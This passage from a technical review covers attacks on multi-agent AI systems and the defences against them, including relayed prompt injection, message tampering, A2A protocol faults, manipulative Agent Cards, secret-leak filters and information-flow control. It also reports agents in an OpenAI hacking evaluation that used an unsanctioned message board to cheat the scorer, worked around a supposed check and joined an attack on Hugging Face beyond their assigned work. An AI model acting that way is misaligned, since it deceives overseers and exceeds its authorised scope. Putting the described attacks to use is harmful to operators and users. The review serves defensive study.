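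The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in every combination of task, framework and topology. It added the unwanted function in 73 to 99% of programming tasks, probably because the function didn't interfere with the program the user asked for. A changed answer to a question is easier for the other agents to notice.

Lun and colleagues later repeated the attack with a newer model, Gemma-4-31B. They wrote their own version because they couldn't find official code. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on multiple-choice questions.

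| Study and framework | Chain | Tree | Everyone can message everyone | Random links |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| He and colleagues, AutoGen | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| He and colleagues, Camel | 81.7% | 48.7% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Lun and colleagues, AutoGen | 20.1% | 57.9% | 83.7% | 78.2% |
| Lun and colleagues, Camel | 89.8% | 1.4% | 26.6% | 3.1% |

The first two rows cover biology questions, and the last two cover a wider set of science questions. He et al. reverse Camel's figures for the tree and the fully connected team in a later table, so it is uncertain which figure belongs to which.

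He and colleagues conclude that the chain is the most vulnerable topology, because each agent receives messages only from the one before it, so an altered message affects every later agent. Lun and colleagues found that the chain was the safest topology in AutoGen but the most dangerous in Camel. The two studies used different models, questions and versions of the attack, but a ranking that changes this easily is a poor basis for choosing a topology.

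The victim's position may matter more. In the fully connected AutoGen team, the attack succeeded 43.9% of the time when it targeted the second agent to speak and 95.3% when it targeted the third, a higher rate than in the chain. In the tree, it succeeded 40.7% of the time against an agent at the bottom and 67.4% against one at the upper level. Discussion between agents seems to help mainly when it happens after the altered message arrives, while another agent can still object.

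Tests on two ready-made teams of agents that write software fit this explanation. MetaGPT passes work along a chain in which no agent checks it, and the attack succeeded in 76 to 100% of tasks, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the agents acting as chief executive and product officer, but it worked in 45 to 69% of tasks through the technology officer and the programmer, which help write the code. ChatDev also fixes the goal and expected output of each phase, which leaves less room for an unrelated instruction.

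These rates reflect both tampering and ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker still had to persuade the victim to follow an instruction. The attack on the AutoGen tree succeeded 19.5% of the time with the least persuasive wording and 40.7% with the most persuasive. Changing "fails" to "passes" in a test report requires no persuasion, since the report contains no instruction and looks exactly like the one the orchestrator expected. The experiments may therefore understate what an attacker on the channel could do with small factual changes.

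### Sending the same message by several routes

Lun and colleagues' MIRROR system sends each message over an odd number of routes, k, and accepts the version that a majority of them deliver. A route is a separate delivery path, such as a different message broker or gateway.

The sender's software computes a digest of the message using SHA-256, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a 32-byte code. Nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same code. Just over half the routes carry the message and its digest, and the others carry only the digest to save bandwidth. The recipient's software accepts a digest only if more than k/2 routes deliver it, and then takes the message from any route whose text matches the digest.

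Suppose the coder's report travels by three routes and an attacker controls route B. The digests here are shortened and invented.

| Route | What the coder's software sends | What the orchestrator's software receives |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A | "Build 41 fails", digest 7c | "Build 41 fails", digest 7c |
| B | "Build 41 fails", digest 7c | "Build 41 passes", digest e1 |
| C | Digest 7c | Digest 7c |

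Anyone can compute a digest, so the attacker has given the false report a correct one, and the report from route B looks valid on its own. Two of the three routes report the digest 7c, which exceeds the threshold of 1.5, so the software accepts 7c and takes the true report from route A. The result would be the same if route B delivered nothing, because the software bases the threshold on the total number of routes, not the number of replies.

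If the attacker also controlled route C, two routes would report e1, and the orchestrator would receive the false report with majority support. If route C broke down instead, no digest would have a majority and the software would reject the message. Ordinary failures therefore count toward the same limit on faulty routes as attacks do.

All of this depends on the routes failing independently. Suppose each route has a 5% chance of being controlled by an attacker. If the three are independent, the chance that the attacker controls at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If all three run on the same company's servers, one break-in gives the attacker all of them, and the chance is still 5%.

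Lun and colleagues turn this into a rule that no single provider, region or administrative domain may carry half or more of the routes. Five routes split 2, 2 and 1 among three providers would survive the loss of any one provider. With three routes, each needs its own provider. An operator can check this in advance only if they know about every shared dependency, and two providers may rent the same servers without their customers knowing.

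In tests of MIRROR with five routes, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two routes and always succeeded when the attacker controlled three or more. With MIRROR, the attack's success rate was 0% in AutoGen and Camel, in all four topologies and on all three sets of tasks. In MetaGPT running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, MIRROR reduced the success rate to zero from 90% on one set of programming tasks and 100% on another.

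The sharp change at one half follows from the voting rule, as Lun and colleagues acknowledge, so these tests mainly confirm that the software has no errors. All five routes ran on one shared system, so the tests did not show whether real routes fail independently. They also did not measure delays or how often harmless differences between routes, such as text reformatted by a gateway, would block a genuine message.

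MIRROR makes no extra model calls. A second language model that judged each message used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended team, and with Camel it blocked up to 44% of legitimate outputs. But MIRROR gives more intermediaries a readable copy of each message. With three routes, two carry the full message, so a report containing a password would pass through two companies' systems instead of one.

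A digital signature gives stronger protection and needs only one route. The sender's software uses a private key to produce a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. An intermediary that changes the message can't produce a new valid code without the private key. Lun and colleagues recommend signatures wherever an organisation already manages such keys. They designed MIRROR for independently run teams that would struggle to issue, store and replace keys.

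### Faults in the stages of an A2A exchange

Lotfi and colleagues examined weaknesses in the rules of the A2A protocol. They assumed that everyone using it obeys every rule and turns on every optional safeguard, so none of their findings depends on a developer's mistake. Their tool used language models to break the specification into 929 statements, then used these to map the 37 states an exchange can be in and the 76 transitions between them. A search of the map found 17 possible faults, and the researchers kept 11 after automated checks and their own review.

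| Stage | What happens | Faults |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Discovery | The client agent reads the remote agent's description of itself | Nobody verifies the claimed skills; the rules on which signing keys to trust have a gap |
| Authentication | The client proves its identity to the remote agent | None listed |
| Initiation | The client sends a message, and the remote agent replies or opens a task | One client can enter another's conversation |
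| Task execution | The remote agent works and sends updates | Updates can leak after access ends; results sent in pieces lack a full integrity check; a task can change between a check and the action that relies on it; nobody verifies the address for notifications |
| Interruption | The remote agent pauses to ask for information or new credentials | Rights can widen; the original user's identity gets lost; agents can delegate in a circle and wait for each other; a paused task has no time limit |
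| Termination | The task finishes, fails or stops | None listed |

Two of these faults are especially relevant to injected instructions and stolen credentials. A2A lets a remote agent continue a conversation across several tasks under a shared identifier. The specification ties each task, but not each conversation, to the client that created it, so another client that knows the identifier can add a task to the conversation. The reply may draw on the first client's private information, and the added text stays in the history that the remote agent uses for the first client's later tasks. The attacker has to learn the identifier first, so the danger also depends on how well each server protects it.

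The other fault arises because each agent authenticates only to the next one. Suppose a user's agent delegates to a booking agent, which delegates to a payment agent. If the payment agent asks for new credentials, its request travels back along the chain to the user, who sees it as coming from their own agent. The protocol doesn't show the user which agent needs the credentials or how many others will handle them. A malicious booking agent can copy them as they pass through. Lotfi and colleagues propose keeping a signed record of the whole delegation chain and issuing tokens that work only for their intended holder.

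The researchers reported these two faults to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes. The researchers also confirmed both faults, and the one about unverified skills, with separate mathematical models. Each fault appeared with A2A's existing protections in place and disappeared when the missing rule was added.

The study covers version 1.0 of the A2A specification, not running software. Developers can add a check on who owns a conversation, and the study doesn't show how many have. But A2A doesn't require the check, so a company can't assume that a partner's software includes it.

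### Agent Cards

The discovery stage relies on an Agent Card, a file in which an agent gives its name, its skills, where to send tasks and how to authenticate. The file is usually at a standard address on the owner's website. An orchestrator reads several agents' cards and chooses an agent, often without a person looking at the cards.

Several of the fields are ordinary prose that goes into the orchestrator's context window, so a stranger can put text in front of the orchestrator before any agent has accepted a task. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists ten ways to abuse this. A card might contain plain instructions or exaggerated claims that make the orchestrator favour one agent. It might also advertise false skills or hide harmful text among irrelevant material.

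The researchers contacted 36.1 million internet domains to see what real cards contain, and found 310 valid cards. Two people read every card independently and agreed on 96.8% of them. After discussing the rest, they classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

The malicious card advertised an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its marketing text included, partway through, a claim that this agent should be the top recommendation for such work. This resembles manipulating a search engine more than stealing data, and the text didn't contain the kind of direct command that simple filters detect.

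Finding one malicious card among 310 suggests that such attacks were rare on the public internet at the time, although so few companies had published cards that attackers had little reason to try. The search would also have missed cards in private registries. The two readers judged only the text, so a card they classed as benign may belong to an agent that steals whatever it receives.

Language models varied widely when they screened the same cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 46% of the benign cards, which would shut out the legitimate agents they belong to. The test did not measure how often a bad card would fool an orchestrator.

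A2A lets the owner of an agent card sign it. A valid signature shows that the card came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the agent has the skills listed on the card. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that an independent organisation could test those skills and sign a statement about them, though this wouldn't guarantee how the agent behaves later.

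### What a signature proves

The same limit applies to messages. Suppose every agent in the four-agent team signs what it sends, and the script from the stranger's bug report ends up in an order from the orchestrator to the coder. The coder's software confirms from the signature that the order came from the orchestrator and arrived unaltered, and the coder then runs the stranger's script.

A valid signature proves that a message was signed with a particular key and hasn't been changed since. It doesn't prove who sent the message, because the key might have been stolen. It also can't prove that the sender was free of injected instructions when it wrote the message, because the software signs whatever text the model produces.

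| Problem | TLS to and from the bus | Majority of routes | Sender's signature |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The bus changes a message | No protection | Recovers the original if most routes are sound | Detects the change |
| The bus sends an old message again | No protection | Detects it if messages carry a number and time | Detects it if messages carry a number and time |
| The bus reads a message | No protection | No protection, and more intermediaries have a copy | No protection without further encryption |
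| The sender passes on an injected instruction | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Signing messages could make a relayed instruction more convincing if developers program agents to trust anything with a valid signature. It would be safer to use the signature only to verify that the orchestrator sent the message, and to decide separately whether the orchestrator should be able to order the action.

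Signing the original bug report wouldn't solve the problem either. The signature covers only the exact text, so it doesn't apply to the reader's summary, which the reader signs as its own. Signatures would still help after an attack, because investigators could trace the instruction from the coder back through the orchestrator to the reader without wondering whether someone had forged a message.

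### A message board that nobody designed

An operator can protect only the channels they know about. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not planned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents used the channel for.

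In the ExploitGym evaluation, agents had to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them fully isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

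On the first evening, agents mostly asked each other questions and requested help. Later they mainly shared information and ideas, most of them about ways to cheat in the evaluation. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams. Others joined larger projects to fool or tamper with the software that scored their work. One of these projects led to the attack on Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack.

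Something like a chain of command also formed on the board. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to this one.

False information spread in the same way. Agents worked out early how to produce the hidden data without completing their tasks, but they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. The agent that set up the board passed this assumption on to a newcomer as fact, and the newcomer became the main organiser. Most of the activity on the board between 9 July and the start of the attack was aimed at getting around this supposed check, which METR understands OpenAI had never added.

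These figures are approximate. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents, and to analyse them they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some messages were also missing from their data. Greenblatt (2026) gives the same totals in his summary, but he was one of the investigators, so this is not independent confirmation.

The attack did not require anyone outside to inject an instruction. According to METR, the agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually those given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and their requests and assignments then reached other agents. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned work. Many already shared the goal of the agents that recruited them, so it is hard to say how many joined because of a message and how many would have tried something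 similar alone.

Signatures or multiple routes would not have helped, because the messages were genuine and the problem was their content. A filter between agents would have helped only if someone had known the messages existed.

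## Filtering and labelling the messages between agents

When an operator knows about a channel, software can examine each message before the recipient's model reads it. Such filters exist, but they mostly check what enters and leaves the system as a whole. El Yagoubi and colleagues reviewed four of them, including Meta's PromptGuard and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, and found that none inspected messages between agents or writes to memory.

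Inside a team, software can do four things to a message:

| Defence | What goes in | What it decides | What it passes on |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tag | A message and its sender's name | Nothing | The message with a label naming the sender |
| Injection classifier | A message | Whether the text gives orders where it shouldn't | The message, a warning or nothing |
| Secret detector | A message, finished or still in progress | Whether it contains a credential or private data | An alarm and the place of the suspected secret |
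| Redaction | A message and the detector's findings | Which findings to remove | The message with those parts deleted or replaced |

### Tags that name the sender

In 2024, alongside their early experiments with replicating injections, Lee and Tiwari tested a tag that put the sending agent's name in front of each message, so that the next model could distinguish an agent's output from a user's request. The tag doesn't block any messages, so it helps only if the receiving model gives the tagged text less authority.

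Tagging alone reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%, but it worked much better in combination with other techniques. When tagging was combined with a standing instruction never to alter the user's instructions, the attack succeeded 3% of the time. The rate was 16% when the software used tagging and also repeated the user's instructions around each agent's reply. Tagging stopped every attack when combined with marking, which inserts a special symbol into text from other agents.

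Marking alone had also stopped every attack at first. Lee and Tiwari then wrote a counterattack that neutralised the symbol, and the attacks' success rate rose to 76%. They wrote all their attacks by hand and point out that automatically generated ones have got past similar defences. As in their other experiments, the models are now obsolete, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

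Claude Code, a current product, tags messages that come from another session, and its tag also identifies only the last sender.

### An injection classifier and three other layers

An injection classifier is a model that developers train to separate text that gives orders from text that only informs. Paul and Nandy put one inside a "sanitiser", which checked every message entering or leaving an agent in their six-agent team. The sanitiser also compared the message's structure with the expected one and enforced a length limit. They added three further layers:

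- Message signing attached a signature and a list of earlier contributors to each message. The recipient's software set aside anything unsigned.
- Tool restrictions limited each agent to the tools for its role, through rules enforced outside the model.
- Anomaly detection compared the traffic between agents with a map of who should send messages to whom, and flagged departures from it.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with each layer alone and with all four.

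| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitiser | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool restrictions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%. Averaging the top row over the 14 types of attack gives 31.2%, but averaging the bottom row gives 3.2%. Either 4.2% or 3.2% would be a large improvement.

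The sanitiser worked best against instructions in tool outputs, where text should contain data and an order stands out. It made no difference to attacks through messages between agents. This is consistent with the difficulty of filtering tasks sent to the coder, since tasks are supposed to contain orders. But the length limit should at least have stopped the attack that floods the recipient's context window. Stopping it would have lowered the average for messages from 31% to about 24%.

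The effect of signing is harder to explain. A relayed instruction carries its sender's valid signature, so Paul and Nandy's argument that an injected instruction can't forge one doesn't apply to it. The list of contributors could help if the recipient's software refused orders that trace back to outside content, but they don't describe such a rule. They also credit signing with blocking only three of the four types of message attack. The fourth, flooding, succeeded 28% of the time, which alone should have kept the average at 7% or higher. The reported average of 2.8% may depend on how the test delivered its messages, and expecting the same protection against a relay would be risky.

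The layers added 225 milliseconds to a 15-message workflow that normally took 4.8 seconds, an increase of 4.7%. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. Paul and Nandy did not measure how many legitimate tasks the agents still completed.

### What error rates do to a hundred messages

A filter can fail by missing a harmful message or flagging a harmless one. Suppose a team sends 100 messages, 10 of which contain a secret the recipient shouldn't have. The filter misses 30% of the secrets and blocks 10% of the harmless messages.

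| | Contains a secret | Harmless |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Delivered | 3 | 81 |
| Blocked | 7 | 9 |

The filter stopped most of the secrets, but more than half of the messages it blocked were harmless. That share rises when secrets are rarer. If one message in 100 contained a secret, the filter would block about ten harmless messages and still have a 30% chance of missing the secret.

The three delivered secrets matter more for some kinds of data than for others. If the ten messages describe ten patients, the filter has protected seven of them. If all ten contain the same deployment key, the owner has to replace the key after a single miss. With independent errors, the chance of catching all ten copies is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Even a filter that missed only 2% would catch all ten just 82% of the time. (In practice a detector will often find or miss every copy of a key together, because the copies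 look alike.)

False alarms add up over a task in the same way. At the 2.3% rate of the classifier in the six-agent team, a task that needs 15 messages has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm, again assuming independent errors. At a 10% rate, the chance is 79%. Whether the task then fails depends on how the software responds to the alarm. A warning may do no harm, while a blocked message may stop the work or lead the orchestrator to try a workaround.

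An operator can usually make a filter stricter, which reduces the misses and increases the false alarms. Only a better detector reduces both.

### Detecting a secret while the model writes it

The simplest secret detectors look for text formatted like a key, or for strings too random to be ordinary words. They examine finished text, so they can miss a secret that an agent has reformatted. In *PRISM*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) propose estimating, as a model generates text, whether it is writing out a credential.

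A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In ordinary writing, several tokens are plausible. When the model copies a key from its context window, nearly all the probability falls on one token at a time. Entropy measures this spread, and is zero when a single token has all the probability. PRISM combines entropy with other signals into a risk score between 0 and 1:

r = σ(w · f + b)

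Here f is a list of 16 signals, w contains a weight for each, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. After training, seven of the signals had a weight of zero. The signal with the largest weight was whether the text so far matches the pattern of an identifier, followed by how concentrated the probability is on a few tokens, and then by low entropy.

PRISM lets a token pass if its score is below 0.30, replaces it with a placeholder if the score is between 0.30 and 0.60, and stops the output if the score is 0.60 or higher. A final check compares the text with a list of known secrets, stored as hashed eight-character fragments. This is possible for keys because their owner knows exactly what they are. The check caught nothing extra in the tests.

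Entropy falls just as low when a model copies a file name as when it leaks a secret, so low entropy alone doesn't indicate a leak. During training, entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.094 in leaking outputs and 0.183 in clean ones, but both groups varied so much that they overlapped heavily. PRISM therefore also needs the signals from the text.

Tapwal and colleagues trained the weights on 195 tasks with a simulated healthcare repository and tested them on 2,000 tasks with a simulated payments repository that had different secrets. Some tasks were ordinary requests, and others pressed the agents to disclose credentials. The four agents worked in sequence, ran small open models from 2023 and 2024, and shared a growing context. The table gives part of the comparison.

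| Defence | Tasks that leaked a secret |
| :- | :- |
| None | 71.2% |
| TruffleHog, a pattern and randomness scanner | 64.2% |
| Instructions in the agents' prompts | 49.3% |
| detect-secrets, another scanner | 43.3% |
| Span Tagger, a trained model that labels parts of finished text | 15.0% |
| PRISM | 0.0% |

PRISM added an average of 5.5 milliseconds per task. The other methods ran with their default settings, so a tuned scanner might have done better.

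PRISM has a reported detection rate of 71.2%, although no tasks leaked when it was used. Tapwal and colleagues seem to have divided by all 2,000 tasks instead of the 1,424 (71.2%) that leaked without a defence. For almost every method, the reported detection rate equals the drop in the share of leaking tasks. Span Tagger, for example, lowered that share by 56.2 percentage points and has a detection rate of 56.2%. If the rates were calculated this way, 71.2% is the highest possible score and means that PRISM stopped every leak. Tapwal and colleagues instead attribute the discrepancy to suspicious passages that the token-by-token monitoring missed but that didn't end in a complete leak.

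The number of false alarms is much less certain. Tapwal and colleagues report none in the main test, but about one alarm in seven was false on a subset of 200 tasks. In the main test, 31% of the clean tasks had risk scores between 0.65 and 0.75, above the level at which PRISM is supposed to stop the output. They also report that 67.9% of tasks reached that level and that 89.3% of outputs came through unmodified, but the two figures can't both be true of the same outputs.

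In 18 of 25 interventions examined, PRISM first stopped the planner, the agent at the start of the line, which had not yet received any secret. Tapwal and colleagues present this as an early warning. But the planner can't have been writing out a credential it didn't have, so PRISM must have responded to something else, perhaps talk of credentials. Stopping a task at the planning stage prevents the leak, but it may also keep the task from being completed.

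PRISM's detection rate stayed above 95% under all eight ways of reformatting the secrets, whereas adding spaces cut the detection rate of detect-secrets from 98.6% to 4.1%. However, the researchers seem to have reformatted outputs that the models had already written, which would have left the token probabilities unchanged. Consistent with this, PRISM's average risk score hardly changed. A model that disguises a secret as it writes could produce different probabilities.

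The full version also needs those probabilities, which the owner of a commercial model may not provide. A text-only version leaked in 1.4% of cases on a subset of 200 tasks.

### Asking who will receive the value

Blanket redaction removes everything that looks sensitive. In the earlier clinic example, it would delete the diagnosis from the scheduling agent's message, along with the policy number that the insurance agent needs. To avoid this, Ogundoyin and Ikram built RECONS, a filter that checks whether each recipient is allowed to have a given value.

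RECONS works in three steps. The detection step uses patterns, a model that recognises names and similar items, and a language model that looks for sensitive facts in ordinary prose. The decision step then compares each finding with a policy that lists which agents may see which fields. Anything the policy permits goes through unchanged.

The last step replaces the rest according to the type of data. An account number becomes another string in the same format, which only someone with the key can turn back into the original. A name becomes a consistent pseudonym. A language model rewrites a confidential remark up to three times, and RECONS deletes the remark if the detector still flags it. So the insurance agent would receive the policy number unchanged and a vaguer phrase, or nothing, in place of the diagnosis.

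Ogundoyin and Ikram tested RECONS on 405 of the scenarios from their leakage measurements. These scenarios contained 34,581 values that the filter should block and 303 that it should let through.

| Filter | Unauthorised values still disclosed | Authorised values that arrived |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio, a general tool for removing personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
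| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.81% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS was therefore slightly worse than blanket redaction at keeping values from the wrong agents and far better at delivering them to the right ones. The evidence for better delivery is limited because it comes from only 10 of the 405 scenarios. The table also reports that no authorised values arrived when there was no filter, although all of them should have, which raises doubts about how the measure counts them.

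The fixed list, which permits or forbids each field regardless of the recipient, delivered every authorised value. Checking the recipient as well blocked about 190 more unauthorised values but lost 18 authorised ones. Most of the gain over blanket redaction therefore came from having a list of permitted fields. However, the scenarios permit very few fields, so they seldom included values that one agent may see and another may not, which might come up constantly in a real company.

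RECONS can check the recipient only for messages between agents and reads from shared memory. A tool input goes to a program, so RECONS uses the list of fields instead. Tool inputs had the highest rate of remaining disclosures, at 43.9%.

Ogundoyin and Ikram tried blocking any value whose recipient could in turn send messages to an unauthorised agent. The rule failed in a small trial, where it would have blocked 14 of 17 legitimate disclosures, because almost every agent in a well-connected team can reach every other.

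Of the 10,116 unauthorised values that got past RECONS, the detector missed 95.5%, and no policy about recipients can stop a value that goes undetected. Detection was weakest for facts with no fixed format, such as diagnoses and legal strategies. 55.7% of these got through, compared with 23.3% of account numbers and other values with a recognisable format. An access key most resembles the second group.

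In another 4.5% of the failures, RECONS could not identify a recipient. Only seven values remained after RECONS treated them, and six of those were statements such as "no criminal history", where it is debatable whether anything leaked.

### What redaction costs

Deleting private data is useful only if the agents can still do their job. El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude from AgentLeak that current defences can't both protect the internal channels and keep agents completing their tasks. The size of the loss in task success is unclear. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite AgentLeak for a loss of 30 to 65 percentage points in one passage and an incompatible figure of 4.7 points in another. Many companies would accept the smaller loss but almost no company would accept the larger one, so operators would have to measure the loss on their own tasks.

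The RECONS tests don't settle the matter, because they measured whether authorised values arrived, not whether the agents finished their work. On a separate measure of how well the text kept its meaning, blanket redaction scored 99.3% and RECONS 83.5%. Ogundoyin and Ikram advise against reading this as a practical advantage for blanket redaction. A redacted sentence can still read smoothly while lacking the one number the recipient needed.

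### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Attackers who know which filter they face and adapt to it have defeated many published defences. The low success rates for injected instructions are therefore best read as results against attackers who didn't adapt. One revision of the attack raised its success rate against marking from 0% to 76%, and a real attacker can keep trying new wordings for as long as the operator lets messages in. Paul and Nandy revised their attack texts to get past the agents' standing instructions but not the four added layers, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might succeed more than 4.2% of the time.

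Tapwal and colleagues likewise left out attackers who deliberately disturb the signals PRISM relies on, for example by splitting a secret into pieces or padding it with predictable text. An injected instruction could tell an agent to do either.

Adaptation matters less for accidental leaks, because an agent that forwards too much of a patient's file isn't trying to hide it. RECONS was tested mostly on this kind of leak. Its 29.25% is a reasonable estimate for ordinary over-sharing in similar tasks, but not for how many secrets would escape if an attacker told the agents to disguise them.

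## Separating privileges and tracking where data came from

Some defences assume that an attacker will eventually get past every filter and fool an agent. Microsoft recommends designing agents on the assumption that a prompt injection can trigger anything the agent could do at its user's request. Narrowed tokens limit what a fooled agent is authorised to do, and role-scoped memory limits the information it starts with. Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, and restricts where labelled data may go or what it may influence.

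### Two labels and a rule for combining them

The trust label records whether an outsider could have written or altered a piece of data, and the secrecy label records who may read it. A bug report that anyone may post is untrusted and public, while the deployment key is trusted and secret.

When a model writes a message after reading several texts, nobody can say exactly which of them influenced it, so the software assumes that all of them did. The message becomes as untrusted as its least trusted source and as secret as its most secret one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the secrecy label as a set of permitted readers. Combining two sources leaves only the people who may read both:

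{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the labels against a policy. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. It may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. An operator can require either condition or both, depending on the tool.

### The stranger's command with labels attached

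In the four-agent team, the trust labels would develop like this:

| Text | What went into it | Trust label |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Owner's request to fix reported bugs | The owner's own words | Trusted |
| Bug report | A stranger's words | Untrusted |
| Reader's summary | The bug report | Untrusted |
| Orchestrator's task for the coder | The owner's request and the summary | Untrusted |
| Coder's shell command | The task and the source code | Untrusted, so the software blocks it |

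The reader's rewording removed the stranger's name and any suspicious phrasing, but the label is stored in the surrounding software, where no model can edit it. The command therefore won't run, even if the coder's model accepts the task as legitimate.

Secrecy labels would also have stopped the deployer's error log from reaching the orchestrator. The log contained the deployment key, which only the deployer may read, so the software would have applied the same restriction to the log.

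The same rule also blocks the repair the owner wanted. Every repair begins with a stranger's report, so every command the coder runs for it has an untrusted source. Label-based designs differ mainly in how they let agents do useful work despite this.

### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps an agent's decisions trusted by making them before the planning model has any contact with untrusted data. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes it as primarily a plan-first design. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A separate model without tools later reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. Its answers go into variables, which the program can pass to a tool without showing their contents to the planner.

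Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a manager. The plan already names the manager as the recipient, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add another. It can still distort the summary, because the model that writes the summary reads the email. CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, but not whether the text it sends is true.

Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of its tasks, compared with 61.9% for an agent without a defence. They had cut the planner's maximum retries from ten to three to save computing time. They put the original result at about 35%, so CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks by close to half in both cases.

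A fixed plan works when a request's steps are known at the start. A coder debugging a crash has to run something and read the error before deciding what to try next, so the steps can't be planned in advance.

ControlValve, also from 2025, permits only approved sequences of agent calls. For a request to display a file, the approved sequence might contain only the file-reading agent. The false error message in the tests by Triedman and colleagues would then fail, because it needed the orchestrator to call the code-running agent next. The stranger's bug report is harder to stop because it travels from the reader through the orchestrator to the coder, the same sequence an operator would approve for a repair. A rule about the order of calls can't distinguish a harmful task from a useful one if both follow the same sequence.

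### Carrying labels through the work

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner revise its plan as results come in. When a tool returns a result less trusted than the conversation so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without opening it. If the planner opens the variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the software refuses any later action that requires trust.

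As a middle course, the planner can have an isolated model answer a question about the variable in a restricted format. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar entry, the planner needs only a yes or no answer to "Do these emails contain a meeting request?" A stranger who controls the emails then controls only one bit of what the planner sees. An operator may reasonably decide that one bit is too little to carry an instruction and let the planner act on it.

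FIDES guarantees that no tool call breaks the policy, provided that the labels are correct and the user, the planner's set-up and the tools are trustworthy. For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. It means that if the steps an agent took were applied to two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, the resulting public data would be the same, so none of those steps copied a secret into public data.

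An observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. If an agent books a courier only when a confidential contract has been signed, the booking reveals that the contract was signed. Preventing this would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after an agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

The FIDES evaluation used GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The attack counts come from runs with injected instructions, and the completion rates from runs without them.

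| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks. However, its average completion rate across the four areas was about 34 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary agent without checks. Some of this loss occurred because the model used variables clumsily, and a better model reduced it. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. Both models are now old, so current ones may lose less.

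The zeros depend on two choices the researchers made. First, they checked by hand the three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successful against FIDES, and reclassified them. The kinds of cases they reclassified included actions their policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link. Second, they labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A real operator has to guess which fields an attacker will use, and a field wrongly labelled as trusted gets no protection.

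### What changes when labels cross between agents

In FIDES, one program runs the conversation, stores the labels and checks every call. In a team of agents, several programs share this work, so each channel between them needs a way to carry labels. The labels have to travel alongside the message text rather than in it, because a model could reword or drop them. Shared memory has to store them too. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential financial forecast and, in another session three days later, copies it into a report. If the memory kept the forecast but not its label, the later session would have no label showing that the forecast needed protection.

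An intermediary on the channel could also change a message's label from "untrusted" to "trusted". A signature covering both the message and its label would expose the change, though it wouldn't show that the sender had chosen the right label.

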